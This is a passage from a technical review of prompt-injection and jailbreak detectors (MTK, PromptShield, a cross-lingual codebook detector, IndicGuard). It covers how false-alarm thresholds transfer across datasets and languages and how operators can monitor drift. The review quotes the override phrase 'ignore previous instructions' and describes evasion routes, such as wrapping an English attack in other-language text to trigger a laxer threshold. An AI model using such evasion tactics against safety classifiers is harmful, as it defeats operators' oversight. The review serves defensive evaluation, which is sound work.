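With k = 5, r is 3 if no malicious example is nearer than the five harmless ones, and 5 if two malicious examples are nearer than all of them. MTK records r at every layer and passes the sequence to an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual data points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. MTK trains the forest only on harmless prompts, so the forest detects unusual sequences rather than high values of r. On three of the four models, SAA prompts have fewer malicious examples ahead of their nearest harmless ones than harmless prompts do, so by this measure they look more harmless than the harmless prompts.

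Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank at random while keeping the test prompts and the forest's random settings fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, although the aggregate AUROC had changed little across complete runs of the software. They caution that the variation between banks wasn't always larger than the sampling error of the test prompts. The banks supplied with MTK also did unusually well. Compared with about 50 random seeds, the released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. They draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but a user who builds a new bank will probably get somewhat worse results.

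To test for a causal effect, they replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% false positive rate each time and averaged the results over three banks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that MTK caught.

| Model | SAA, control | SAA, SAA-like examples | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-like examples |
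|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 35.7 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 0.9 | 100.0 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK detects every SAA prompt once the new examples are added, but its detection of the other eleven families falls by six or seven points. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common SAA is among the attacks an operator receives. On Llama-2, detection of the other families is no lower than in the control. On Mistral, adding the examples is clearly a mistake, since detection of SAA falls slightly and detection of everything else drops drastically. An operator who adds examples of a new attack to the bank therefore needs to reset the threshold and test the old attacks again.

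Formatting errors in the bank can also affect AUROC. Three badly formatted entries in the Llama-2 bank often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random banks, SAA's AUROC rose with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious examples lowered the AUROC. So some of MTK's apparent ability to rank SAA came from formatting errors, although the errors had little effect on detection at the 5% budget.

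### Chat and application data in PromptShield

A company that offers a language model to other developers may want one detector for all its traffic. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case with two kinds of text. In conversational data, a person writes directly to the model. In application-structured data, software combines its own instruction with material to process, such as a passage to summarise. Jacob and colleagues count indirect injections as attacks, but not jailbreaks. They therefore treat all conversational data as harmless, reasoning that there is no application to subvert and users are unlikely to attack themselves.

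Their detector is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 20,000 texts, about half of them attacks. They tested it on about 24,000 texts from other datasets. The table shows the percentage of injections caught at each FPR by this detector, by DeBERTa, a much smaller encoder trained the same way, and by two earlier detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
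| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the larger PromptShield detector has a precision of about 9% at a 1% FPR and 40% at a 0.1% FPR. The stricter threshold is probably more practical, even though it misses a third of the attacks. Jacob and colleagues report that Meta's evaluation of Prompt Guard gave a TPR of 71% at a 1% FPR. On Jacob and colleagues' benchmark, Prompt Guard's default threshold of 0.5 gave a TPR of 22.8% and an FPR of 2.9%, and they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to reduce the FPR to about 1%.

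All of these are oracle thresholds for false alarms, because Jacob and colleagues set them on the test data. They say they should have used validation data. The strictest results also rest on very few texts, since an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 texts were harmless. The comparison with earlier detectors somewhat favours PromptShield, because its training and test attacks use the same four basic templates, although with different wording and underlying texts.

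Jacob and colleagues also tested whether thresholds set on application data transfer to chat, using both the full detector and a version trained without chat.

| FPR on application data | FPR on chat, trained with chat | FPR on chat, trained without chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

The threshold transfers much better here than from Dolly to ToxicChat, particularly when the training data include chat. But at the strictest threshold, the detector trained with chat catches 53.7% of injections in application data, compared with 70.9% for the version trained without it. An operator who only screens application data may therefore prefer the version without chat.

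The chat data are also cleaner than real traffic. They include Dolly instructions and conversations from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. To keep jailbreaks out, Jacob and colleagues removed every LMSYS conversation that a moderation model scored above 1% for toxicity. This filter probably also removed many harmless prompts about violence, crime or sex, which are among the most likely to cause false alarms. The same thresholds may therefore produce higher FPRs on unfiltered chat than the low ones in the table.

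### ToxicChat and WildChat as stand-ins for real traffic

ToxicChat and WildChat come from real users, but not from the users of any particular product. Lin and colleagues took ToxicChat's 10,166 prompts from a public demonstration of Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Visitors to an anonymous demonstration probably experiment more than customers using a bank's help service. Lin and colleagues say that busier services such as ChatGPT would better reflect the range of users. They kept only the first message of each conversation, so ToxicChat can't be used to measure how scores change over a conversation.

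Labelling errors matter more when the FPR budget is strict. Lin and colleagues labelled 1.75% of the prompts as jailbreaks, and Tehabsim and colleagues relied on automatic labels to decide which WildChat prompts were harmless. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts, or ten prompts. If five of those ten are really attacks, the FPR on harmless prompts is only about 0.5%, and the threshold is higher than it needs to be. Mislabelling one prompt in 200 is enough to cause this. Such errors would exaggerate both how far the Dolly threshold exceeds its FPR budget and how much detection is lost by resetting it.

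Neither collection represents a system that mainly reads emails, web pages or tool output. An internal tool that sends nearly identical requests all day might have a far lower FPR than either collection suggests, while a legal assistant might have a far higher one. Across the studies, thresholds set on tidy, curated or synthetic text usually produce too many false alarms on real chat, but the increase varies too much between detectors and models for an operator to take a correction factor from these studies. ToxicChat is also more than 99% English, so it shows almost nothing about how a threshold behaves in other languages.

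## Does one threshold work in every language?

An operator who uses one threshold for all languages can meet a false-positive budget on average even if the FPR for one language is several times the rate for the others. In the normal-distribution example, suppose that 90% of harmless texts are in English, with a mean score of 0, and the other 10% are in a language with a mean score of 0.7. At a threshold of 2.47, the FPR is 0.7% for English and 3.9% for the other language, but an operator who monitors only the overall rate would see 1%.

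### How language changes a score

Most detectors are trained on far more English than any other language. The training and evaluation data of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for harmful prompts in 46 languages, contain about 470,000 English records and an average of about 17,000 for each other language. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on machine-translated data in 13 languages and intended for use in 100. Detectors tend to do worse in languages missing from their training data. In *IndicGuard* (2026), Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues fine-tuned a moderation model on English and ten Indic languages. The model's F1 on user prompts is between 0.87 and 0.89 in those languages, but 0.77 in Dogri and 0.75 in Konkani, which were not in the training data.

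Tokenization can also matter. A tokenizer built mostly on English text often splits a sentence in another script into several times as many tokens, so a fixed length limit cuts the text off sooner. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tested detectors of indirect injections in English and Bangla. Its neural detector processes only 256 tokens, and some of the injections come at the end of a document, so the limit may cut off some of the Bangla ones. The paper does not report how many inputs exceed the limit.

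A detector that flags "ignore previous instructions" must also recognise the phrase in translation. Detectors based on words or characters can't do this without examples in the new language. English and Bangla, for instance, don't even share an alphabet. Machine-translated text may also differ in style from what native speakers write. Many people mix languages within a prompt, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters with English technical terms. Bramhecha and colleagues say such mixing makes moderation in India particularly difficult, but they don't report separate results for it.

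These effects can move scores in either direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes some false alarms on ordinary prompts to surface features, such as unusual formatting, that a classifier has learned to associate with harm. An unfamiliar script could raise scores in the same way. A detector that looks for similarity to known English attacks would more likely give lower scores to text in other languages.

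### An English codebook for four languages

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a detector of this second kind. Their codebook is a fixed list of 13,811 English attack prompts. An embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings by similar vectors in any of its languages, converts the codebook and each new prompt into vectors. The score is the prompt's highest cosine similarity to any entry:

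s(x) = max over c in the codebook of f(x) · c,

where f(x) is the prompt's vector, scaled to length one.

Alanova and colleagues tested the detector on four English collections and on translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They translated both attacks and harmless texts, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a smaller open model. The table shows AUROC, followed by the TPR at a 1% FPR, for English and the Google translations.

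| Test collection | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.830, 25.6% | 0.810, 22.2% | 0.792, 22.8% | 0.782, 21.1% |
| SafeGuard | 0.993, 91.9% | 0.988, 85.3% | 0.991, 87.7% | 0.984, 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.719, 23.0% | 0.693, 18.0% | 0.702, 21.0% | 0.704, 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.620, 3.3% | 0.631, 5.8% | 0.619, 5.3% | 0.612, 6.4% |

The test collection affects the results much more than the language does. SafeGuard consists largely of attacks that follow familiar templates, and the detector catches most of them in all four languages. Aegis covers unsafe content in general, and the detector catches almost none of it even in English. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmless prompts, so its 1% FPR means one false alarm.

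The choice of embedding model can matter more for some languages than for others. On prompt-injection-safety, multilingual-e5-large has a higher English AUROC than the model in the table (0.852 against 0.830). But on the M2M100 Chinese translations, it catches only 4.8% of attacks at a 1% FPR, compared with 21.6% for the model in the table. A developer who chose between them by English AUROC would have picked the worse one for Chinese.

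In their main text, Alanova and colleagues give a much lower AUROC for the SafeGuard translations, between 0.847 and 0.884. These figures are incompatible with their detailed results. On the M2M100 Russian translation, one threshold catches 93.1% of attacks at an FPR of 4.6%. That requires an AUROC of at least 0.88, but the main text gives 0.854. The low figures closely match the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR at a threshold of 0.70, so the calculation probably used yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Most of the apparent loss of ranking ability after translation therefore came from the threshold.

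### One threshold for the codebook detector

Alanova and colleagues say they chose thresholds on validation data from prompt-injection-safety, but the thresholds for a 1% FPR differ between test collections, so they appear to be oracle thresholds. The English threshold is 0.679 on SafeGuard and 0.805 on Aegis. Across the four languages, thresholds range from 0.656 to 0.679 on SafeGuard and from 0.727 to 0.805 on Aegis. Setting a separate threshold for each language would therefore not have solved the larger problem that different harmless texts in the same language need different thresholds.

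Where language makes a difference, the English threshold is too high for translations. On Aegis, the threshold that gives a 0.9% FPR in English is well above 0.727, which gives about the same rate in Arabic. Using the English threshold on Arabic text would therefore cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

For simplicity, Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. They set it on English validation data to give an FPR of about 1%, and they say the FPR stays within this limit in most of the cross-lingual tests. This is roughly true on SafeGuard, but on prompt-injection-safety a threshold of 0.729 flags 28.4% of harmless English texts, and the lower threshold of 0.66 must flag at least as many.

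They don't state the threshold for another set of results, but the figures for prompt-injection-safety are consistent with a value of about 0.66. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts flagged.

| Translation | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | – | – | – |
| Google Translate | – | 55.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| M2M100 | – | 43.9 | 37.9 | 29.0 |

English speakers would be worst off here, probably because harmless English prompts resemble an English codebook more than their translations do. The two Arabic figures also differ by 17 percentage points, although the language and the original texts are the same. An FPR measured on one program's translations may be a poor guide to the FPR on another program's translations, let alone on prompts written by native speakers.

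Enlarging the codebook also raises the false-alarm rate. Because the score is a maximum, a new entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. On the M2M100 Arabic translations, the rate rises from 15.6% with a quarter of the codebook to 29.0% with all of it. As with MTK's bank of reference examples, a developer who adds new attacks to the codebook has to set the threshold again.

The study's most impressive result comes from a threshold far below the one for a 1% FPR. Alanova and colleagues report that the filter prevents 96.2% of successful jailbreaks on prompt-injection-safety, averaged over three language models and all the languages. Judging by the reported success rates, it blocked all but eight of 500 attacks in M2M100 Russian, or 98.4%, compared with 22.2% at a 1% FPR. In the results that appear to use a threshold of 0.66, the filter catches 81.6% of the Russian attacks but also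 flags 43.9% of harmless texts, so catching 98.4% would presumably mean flagging even more.

### Do thresholds fail before rankings?

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when the data shift, a classifier's threshold fails before its ranking of inputs does. If this held across languages, resetting the threshold for each language would recover most of the lost performance.

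Luo and colleagues' detector inserts three learned vectors into the system part of a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and records the attention from the end of the prompt to these vectors. An ensemble of decision trees turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, meant to identify harmful requests whether or not they are jailbreaks. They trained the detector on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

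They then paraphrased, translated and encoded held-out prompts, applying the same changes to harmless and harmful prompts so that the changes could not reveal the label. They also tested on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of adversarial prompts. The frozen threshold was 0.5, and they chose the reset threshold using a labelled subset of each target set.

| Test data | AUROC | F1, frozen | F1, reset |
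|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round trip (control) | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

F1 at the frozen threshold falls by more than AUROC on all four shifted sets, but the two measures have different scales, so comparing the falls does not show whether the threshold or the classifier's ranking failed first. A better test is to reset the threshold and measure how much F1 recovers. Resetting recovers less than a third of the loss on WildJailbreak, about a quarter on French and less than a fifth on the paraphrases. On Chinese it makes F1 slightly worse, perhaps because the labelled slice was too small to find a good threshold for the rest.

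Lower prevalence probably explains some of the remaining loss in F1. If a share π of prompts is harmful, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In the held-out source data, 78% of prompts are harmful, so flagging everything would score 0.87. This is higher than the F1 with the reset threshold on any of the four shifted sets, so those sets almost certainly contain a smaller share of harmful prompts. That would lower F1 even if the TPR and FPR stayed the same.

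Luo and colleagues tested this by reweighting the data so that harmful prompts made up half of every set. On WildJailbreak, the best source threshold then gave an F1 of 0.790, almost equal to the oracle's 0.796. Of the six scores they compared this way, three had gaps to the oracle of less than 0.01. The other three, including a score adapted from HiddenDetect and one based on the model's tendency to refuse, had gaps between 0.10 and 0.31. How well a threshold transfers therefore depends on the score as well as on the shift.

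The same detector looks much worse under a strict limit on false positives. Luo and colleagues used 500 harmless source prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), and it flagged 1.2% of other harmless prompts from the source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts and 3% of harmful ones, whereas an oracle threshold would have caught 25% of the harmful ones. The results do not conflict, because the threshold with the best F1 lies where the two classes overlap, while the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Those scores can shift differently from the rest.

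When the false-positive limit is strict, an AUROC of 0.80 is a serious ranking failure. If the two classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, the source AUROC would correspond to a TPR of about 77% at a 1% FPR. The Chinese and French AUROCs would correspond to about 13% and 11%, even with the threshold reset perfectly for each language. Luo and colleagues did not report these rates for Chinese and French, so the figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that moving the threshold would restore very little of the lost detection in either language.

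The classifier that converts the measurements into a score also affects the ranking. Logistic regression, a linear classifier and decision trees all had a source AUROC of about 0.98, so validation on the source data alone would not have revealed how differently they perform under shift. Across the shifted sets, average AUROC fell to 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for the linear classifier and 0.75 for the trees.

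### Remapped scores, encodings and a reversed ranking

Luo and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into more realistic probabilities. They fitted the curve on source data and applied it unchanged to the other sets. The table shows the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.045 | 0.009 |
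| English round trip (control) | 0.041 | 0.171 |
| Paraphrases | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.366 | 0.146 |
| Chinese | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| French | 0.232 | 0.123 |

The curve improved results on every shifted set in the table but made them four times worse on the English control, even though the detector ranked the control prompts as accurately as the source prompts. This may be because the curve reflects the share of harmful prompts in the source, which may have been different in the control.

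On WildJailbreak, the remapped scores gave an F1 of 0.667 without any target labels, close to the oracle's 0.678. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 on the remapped scores is equivalent to a different threshold on the original scores. Using 0.5 on the original scores therefore caused most of the repairable loss on WildJailbreak, and source data alone were enough to find a better threshold.

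Luo and colleagues rewrote the prompts in Base64 and two simple letter-substitution ciphers, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than chance, so no change of threshold could have helped. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but in that test a detector needs only to recognise encoded text. A simple measure of how evenly a text uses its characters separated the two classes almost perfectly. A benchmark that translates only its attacks would have the same flaw, since a detector could score well by flagging every foreign-language prompt.

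The strangest result was for Japanese, where the AUROC was 0.228, so harmless prompts usually scored above harmful ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation program. They found that the Japanese translations were 2.4 times as similar to each other as the English originals, measured by shared three-character sequences. They conclude that the program pushed the prompts towards a single style, and exclude the result as evidence about Japanese itself. They note that reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.772, close to the French and Chinese results.

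The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If all the prompts become more alike, the AUROC should move towards 0.5, and it isn't clear why the order should reverse. Prompts by native speakers might also share many sequences, because Japanese repeats a small set of syllabic characters in its grammatical endings. Luo and colleagues had no such prompts for comparison. An operator couldn't simply reverse the scores, because they would need labelled Japanese prompts to know that the order was wrong.

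### Equal F1 scores can hide unequal false alarms

Studies of multilingual detectors often compare languages by F1, which can hide differences in FPR that matter when setting a threshold. Suppose that test sets in two languages each contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. The detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in the first language, and a TPR of 82.6% and an FPR of 1% in the second. F1 is 0.90 in both, although the detector flags harmless texts ten times as often in the first language.

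Muhtadi and Tazwar measure parity as one minus the difference between the English and Bangla F1 scores. They do not report FPR, but it can be calculated from precision, recall and the share of attacks in the test set. One of their detectors flags every text and has a precision of 71.4%, so attacks must make up 71.4% of the test set (they describe a ratio of about ten attacks to one harmless text, which would be 91%). The last column of the table uses the 71.4% share.

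| Detector | F1 | Parity | FPR, both languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.894 | 0.932 | 53% |
| The same with character frequencies | 0.921 | 0.948 | 11% |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.913 | 0.948 | 7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.836 | 0.999 | 93% |
| DeBERTa, an English model | 0.833 | 0.998 | 100% |

The two detectors with the highest parity are almost useless, because they flag nearly everything in both languages. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that a model can achieve high parity by failing equally in both. The fine-tuned Qwen model has a respectable F1 of 0.894 but flags more than half of the harmless texts.

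They also used the second detector, with a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, to add a warning to suspicious prompts for seven language models. The average share of successful attacks fell by 9.9 percentage points in English and by 5.8 in Bangla. The smaller benefit in Bangla might come from missed attacks, from the way the models responded to the warning, or from the lower success rate of Bangla attacks before the warning was added.

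Differences between percentages can be misleading when all of them are low. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the moderation model ShieldGemma flags 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. A parity score based on this difference would be 0.94, although the model provides no protection in Igbo.

*MrGuard* (2025) instead measures consistency, the share of prompts that receive the same label in English and in translation. Consistency on harmless prompts alone would limit the gap between the two FPRs, because the gap can't exceed the share of prompts whose labels differ. But this limit is loose compared with a strict FPR budget, since 95% consistency would still allow an FPR of 1% in English and 6% in another language.

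### IndicGuard's claim of a stable threshold

Bramhecha and colleagues claim more directly that their moderation model has a stable, calibrated threshold. They cite average F1 scores of 0.8800 on user prompts and 0.8846 on model responses, and conclude from the small difference that the model is not overly cautious and avoids disproportionate false alarms.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion because it is between two tasks averaged over eleven languages, so a high FPR in one language could disappear in the average. Equal F1 scores are also compatible with very different FPRs. The model has no adjustable threshold in this test because it writes "safe" or "unsafe" as text, always choosing the most likely next token. Bramhecha and colleagues do not report the probabilities of its answers.

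F1 scores on user prompts are fairly even across languages, from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English. On jailbreaks the range is wider, from 0.903 in Tamil to 0.951 in English. Without the false positive rate for each language, we can't tell whether Tamil users face more false alarms, weaker detection or both.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the model wrongly refused 0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, an English set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. This figure seems to rest on a single prompt. Accuracy was 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe ones and 58.67% overall, which is possible only if about one prompt in 400 was labeled safe. XSTest has 450 prompts, and the figures match 263 correct answers on 449 prompts labeled unsafe and one on a single prompt labeled safe. The standard version has 250 safe prompts, so the evaluation probably used wrong labels.

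### The missing test on native prompts

None of these studies reports the FPR at a preset threshold on harmless prompts that speakers of other languages wrote themselves. Such tests may exist, particularly for general content moderation, but they don't appear to be routine for prompt-attack detectors. *IndicGuard* comes closest, because its culturally specific test set uses Hindi source material, but it reports only F1.

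Translated prompts are a weak substitute for native ones. They reflect the subjects and habits of English-speaking users, while native prompts contain local topics, spelling and slang. They also carry traces of the translation program, which changed the FPR considerably in the codebook study. A threshold could therefore keep the FPR within budget on translated prompts but not on native ones, or the reverse.

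Native prompts also need reliable labels, and automatic judges may not provide them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares two automatic judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. For attacks in low-resource languages (those with little training text), one judge counted 50% to 80% as successful, depending on the target model, and the other 0% to 6%. The study has no independent labels to show which judge was right. The judges rated the models' responses rather than the prompts, but a developer who uses a language model to label prompts in these languages could face similar disagreement.

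### One threshold or one per language?

The example from the start of this section shows the downsides of each choice. The table assumes that attacks score the same in both languages and that only the scores of harmless texts differ.

| Thresholds | FPR, English | FPR, other language | TPR, English | TPR, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47 for all traffic | 0.7% | 3.9% | 70% | 70% |
| 2.33 for English, 3.03 for the other | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 49% |
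| 3.03 for all traffic | 0.1% | 1.0% | 49% | 49% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false alarm rates but weaken detection in the other language, which attackers could then choose. Applying the strictest threshold to everyone limits false alarms for both groups of users but misses half of all attacks. If attacks in the other language also scored 0.7 higher, separate thresholds would give an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75% in both languages. Separate thresholds are therefore most useful when language shifts all scores by the same amount.

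Separate thresholds for each language also need much more data. The minimum of 299 harmless texts for confirming a 1% budget applies to each language separately. If a language makes up 0.5% of harmless traffic, an operator would have to collect nearly 60,000 harmless texts at random to find that many, or seek out speakers of that language. Small samples make it more likely that at least one threshold is badly wrong. With 200 harmless texts per language, one threshold in twenty has a true FPR above 2.4%, so with ten languages the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

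An operator could reduce the data needed to set thresholds by using the same threshold for similar languages. *CREST* groups languages by similarity to choose its training data, but that doesn't show that harmless prompts within a group get similar scores.

Separate thresholds also require software to identify the language of each prompt. Suppose it mistakes 5% of harmless prompts in the other language for English. The lower English threshold then applies to those prompts, and their FPR is 5.2%, so the overall FPR for that language rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. If the error rate is 30%, as it might be for very short or mixed-language prompts, the overall FPR rises to about 2.3%.

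Errors that attackers cause deliberately are a greater concern. An attacker could surround an English attack with enough text in the other language to make the software apply the higher threshold. Even if the added text didn't change the attack's score, the TPR would fall from 75% to 49%. An operator can limit this by applying the lowest threshold among the languages found in a mixed prompt, but honest users who mix languages would then get more false alarms.

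## How can an operator detect that a threshold no longer holds?

An operator can record every score but usually doesn't know which texts are attacks. The easiest figure to monitor without labels is the alert rate, the share of all texts that the classifier flags. If π is the prevalence,

alert rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

The operator can measure the share of traffic the classifier flags, but can't work out the attack rate, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) from that one number. When attacks are rare, however, it does narrow the FPR to a small range. If the classifier flags 5% of traffic and at most one text in 1,000 is an attack, the FPR must be between about 4.9% and 5.0%, while the TPR could be anything from 0 to 100%.

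### What the alert rate can show

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 1%, which gives an alert rate of 1.08%. If new attacks reduce the TPR to 20%, the alert rate falls only to 1.02%. The operator needs about 270,000 prompts before this difference amounts to three standard errors, even if they know the earlier rate exactly. If the FPR doubles instead, the alert rate rises to 2.08%, and about 1,000 prompts are enough. At 10,000 prompts a day, the operator would detect the rise in false alarms within three hours, but the rise in missed attacks only after about four weeks.

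Even then, the cause would be unclear, because the alert rate would fall by the same amount if the TPR stayed at 80% and attacks became about a quarter as common. A rise in the FPR from 1% to 1.06% would cancel out the fall, and harmless traffic probably varies by more than that from week to week.

Operators can learn more by calculating the alert rate separately for each language, customer and type of text. This would reveal a language with a high false positive rate that isn't visible in the overall alert rate.

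### Comparing old and new data

The alert rate depends only on whether each score reaches the threshold. Two-sample tests use more of the data to check whether old and new texts come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per text, such as the score. For every value z, it takes the share of old scores at or below z and the share of new scores at or below z. The statistic is the largest difference between the two:

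D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

If both samples contain n scores and the score distribution has not changed, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) in only 5% of cases. With 100 prompts in each sample, this limit is 0.19. In the normal-distribution example, a rise of 0.7 in the harmless scores gives a D of about 0.27, so the test would usually detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole embeddings instead of single scores. A function called a kernel gives each pair of texts a similarity, near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. The statistic is

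MMD² = average similarity among old texts + average similarity among new texts − 2 × average similarity between old and new texts.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large it can become by chance, the operator mixes the two samples, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the statistic.

An operator can also train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy above about 53% would be significant at the 5% level.

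In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two collections of small images. They altered the images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on an image classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
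| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful method applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the image classifier's ten output probabilities. Because this meant running ten tests, Rabanser and colleagues required each to be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%. This is convenient for operators of prompt-attack detectors, who can already log the classifier's scores.

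But the method was much weaker when only part of the data had changed. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts when they affected every image and 54% when they affected one image in ten. Attacks usually make up far less than a tenth of traffic. In the normal-distribution example with one attack per 1,000 texts, a fall of 1 in the attack scores gives a D of less than 0.0004. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 25 million prompts in each sample to detect that fall, compared with about 670,000 for the alert rate. The test allows for the same random variation at every score, although chance differences are much smaller near a strict threshold than in the middle of the distribution.

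Rabanser and colleagues don't present their method as a defence against adversaries. An attacker whose prompts score like ordinary harmless ones barely changes the score distribution.

### Shifts that do no harm

A significant test result shows that the data have changed, but the threshold may still work. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the old and new images showed objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the difference, yet the image classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a harmless difference in the slant of the sixes between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

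Large samples make the problem worse. With a million prompts in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect a rise of only 0.005 standard deviations in the scores of harmless prompts. In the normal-distribution example, that rise would increase the FPR from 1.00% to 1.01%.

The test can also be slow to detect a harmful change. Suppose a new product feature produces 1% of harmless traffic and the classifier flags all of it. The FPR roughly doubles, but D is only about 0.01, so the test needs about 37,000 prompts in each sample. An operator watching the alert rate would notice the change after about 1,000 prompts. The alert rate is therefore often the better warning of a rise in false alarms, and distribution tests are more useful for finding out what has changed.

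Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking whether the deployed model gets them right. An operator who reads these prompts might quickly notice an unfamiliar kind of document or a new language. But the model's error rate on these prompts doesn't estimate its error rate on all traffic, because the operator chose them for being unusual.

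### Estimating prevalence and accuracy without labels

The alert-rate equation has a solution if the operator assumes that some of the unknowns have stayed the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that reads chest X-rays. It finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for several months, then in 5% of them in January. To estimate how common pneumonia really is, they assume label shift, so that patients with pneumonia look the same as before and only their number changes. The TPR and FPR from labelled data then still apply, and with two classes

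π = (alert rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For more than two classes, the method solves the corresponding set of equations. The table shows the formula's results for a prompt-attack detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% on validation data.

| Change | Alert rate | True prevalence | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Attacks become five times as common | 1.40% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
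| New attacks reduce the TPR to 20% | 1.02% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| New users raise the FPR to 2% | 2.08% | 0.10% | 1.36% |

The estimate is correct when only the prevalence of attacks changes. New attack types violate the formula's assumption that attacks look as they did in the validation data. If a new attack evades the detector, the operator would conclude that attacks had become rarer.

The method assumes that the TPR and FPR are unchanged, so it can't show that a threshold has lost its operating point. It could help an operator update a cost-based threshold, which depends on prevalence, but only if the operator knows the FPR very precisely. An FPR of 1% measured on 1,000 harmless texts has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. This alone gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of 0.4 points, four times the true prevalence in the example.

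*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. The classifier's confidence in a text is the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the classifier makes errors on 5% of the labelled source data, the method finds the confidence level that 5% of source texts fall below. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new texts that fall below the same level. This confidence level is separate from the threshold for flagging attacks.

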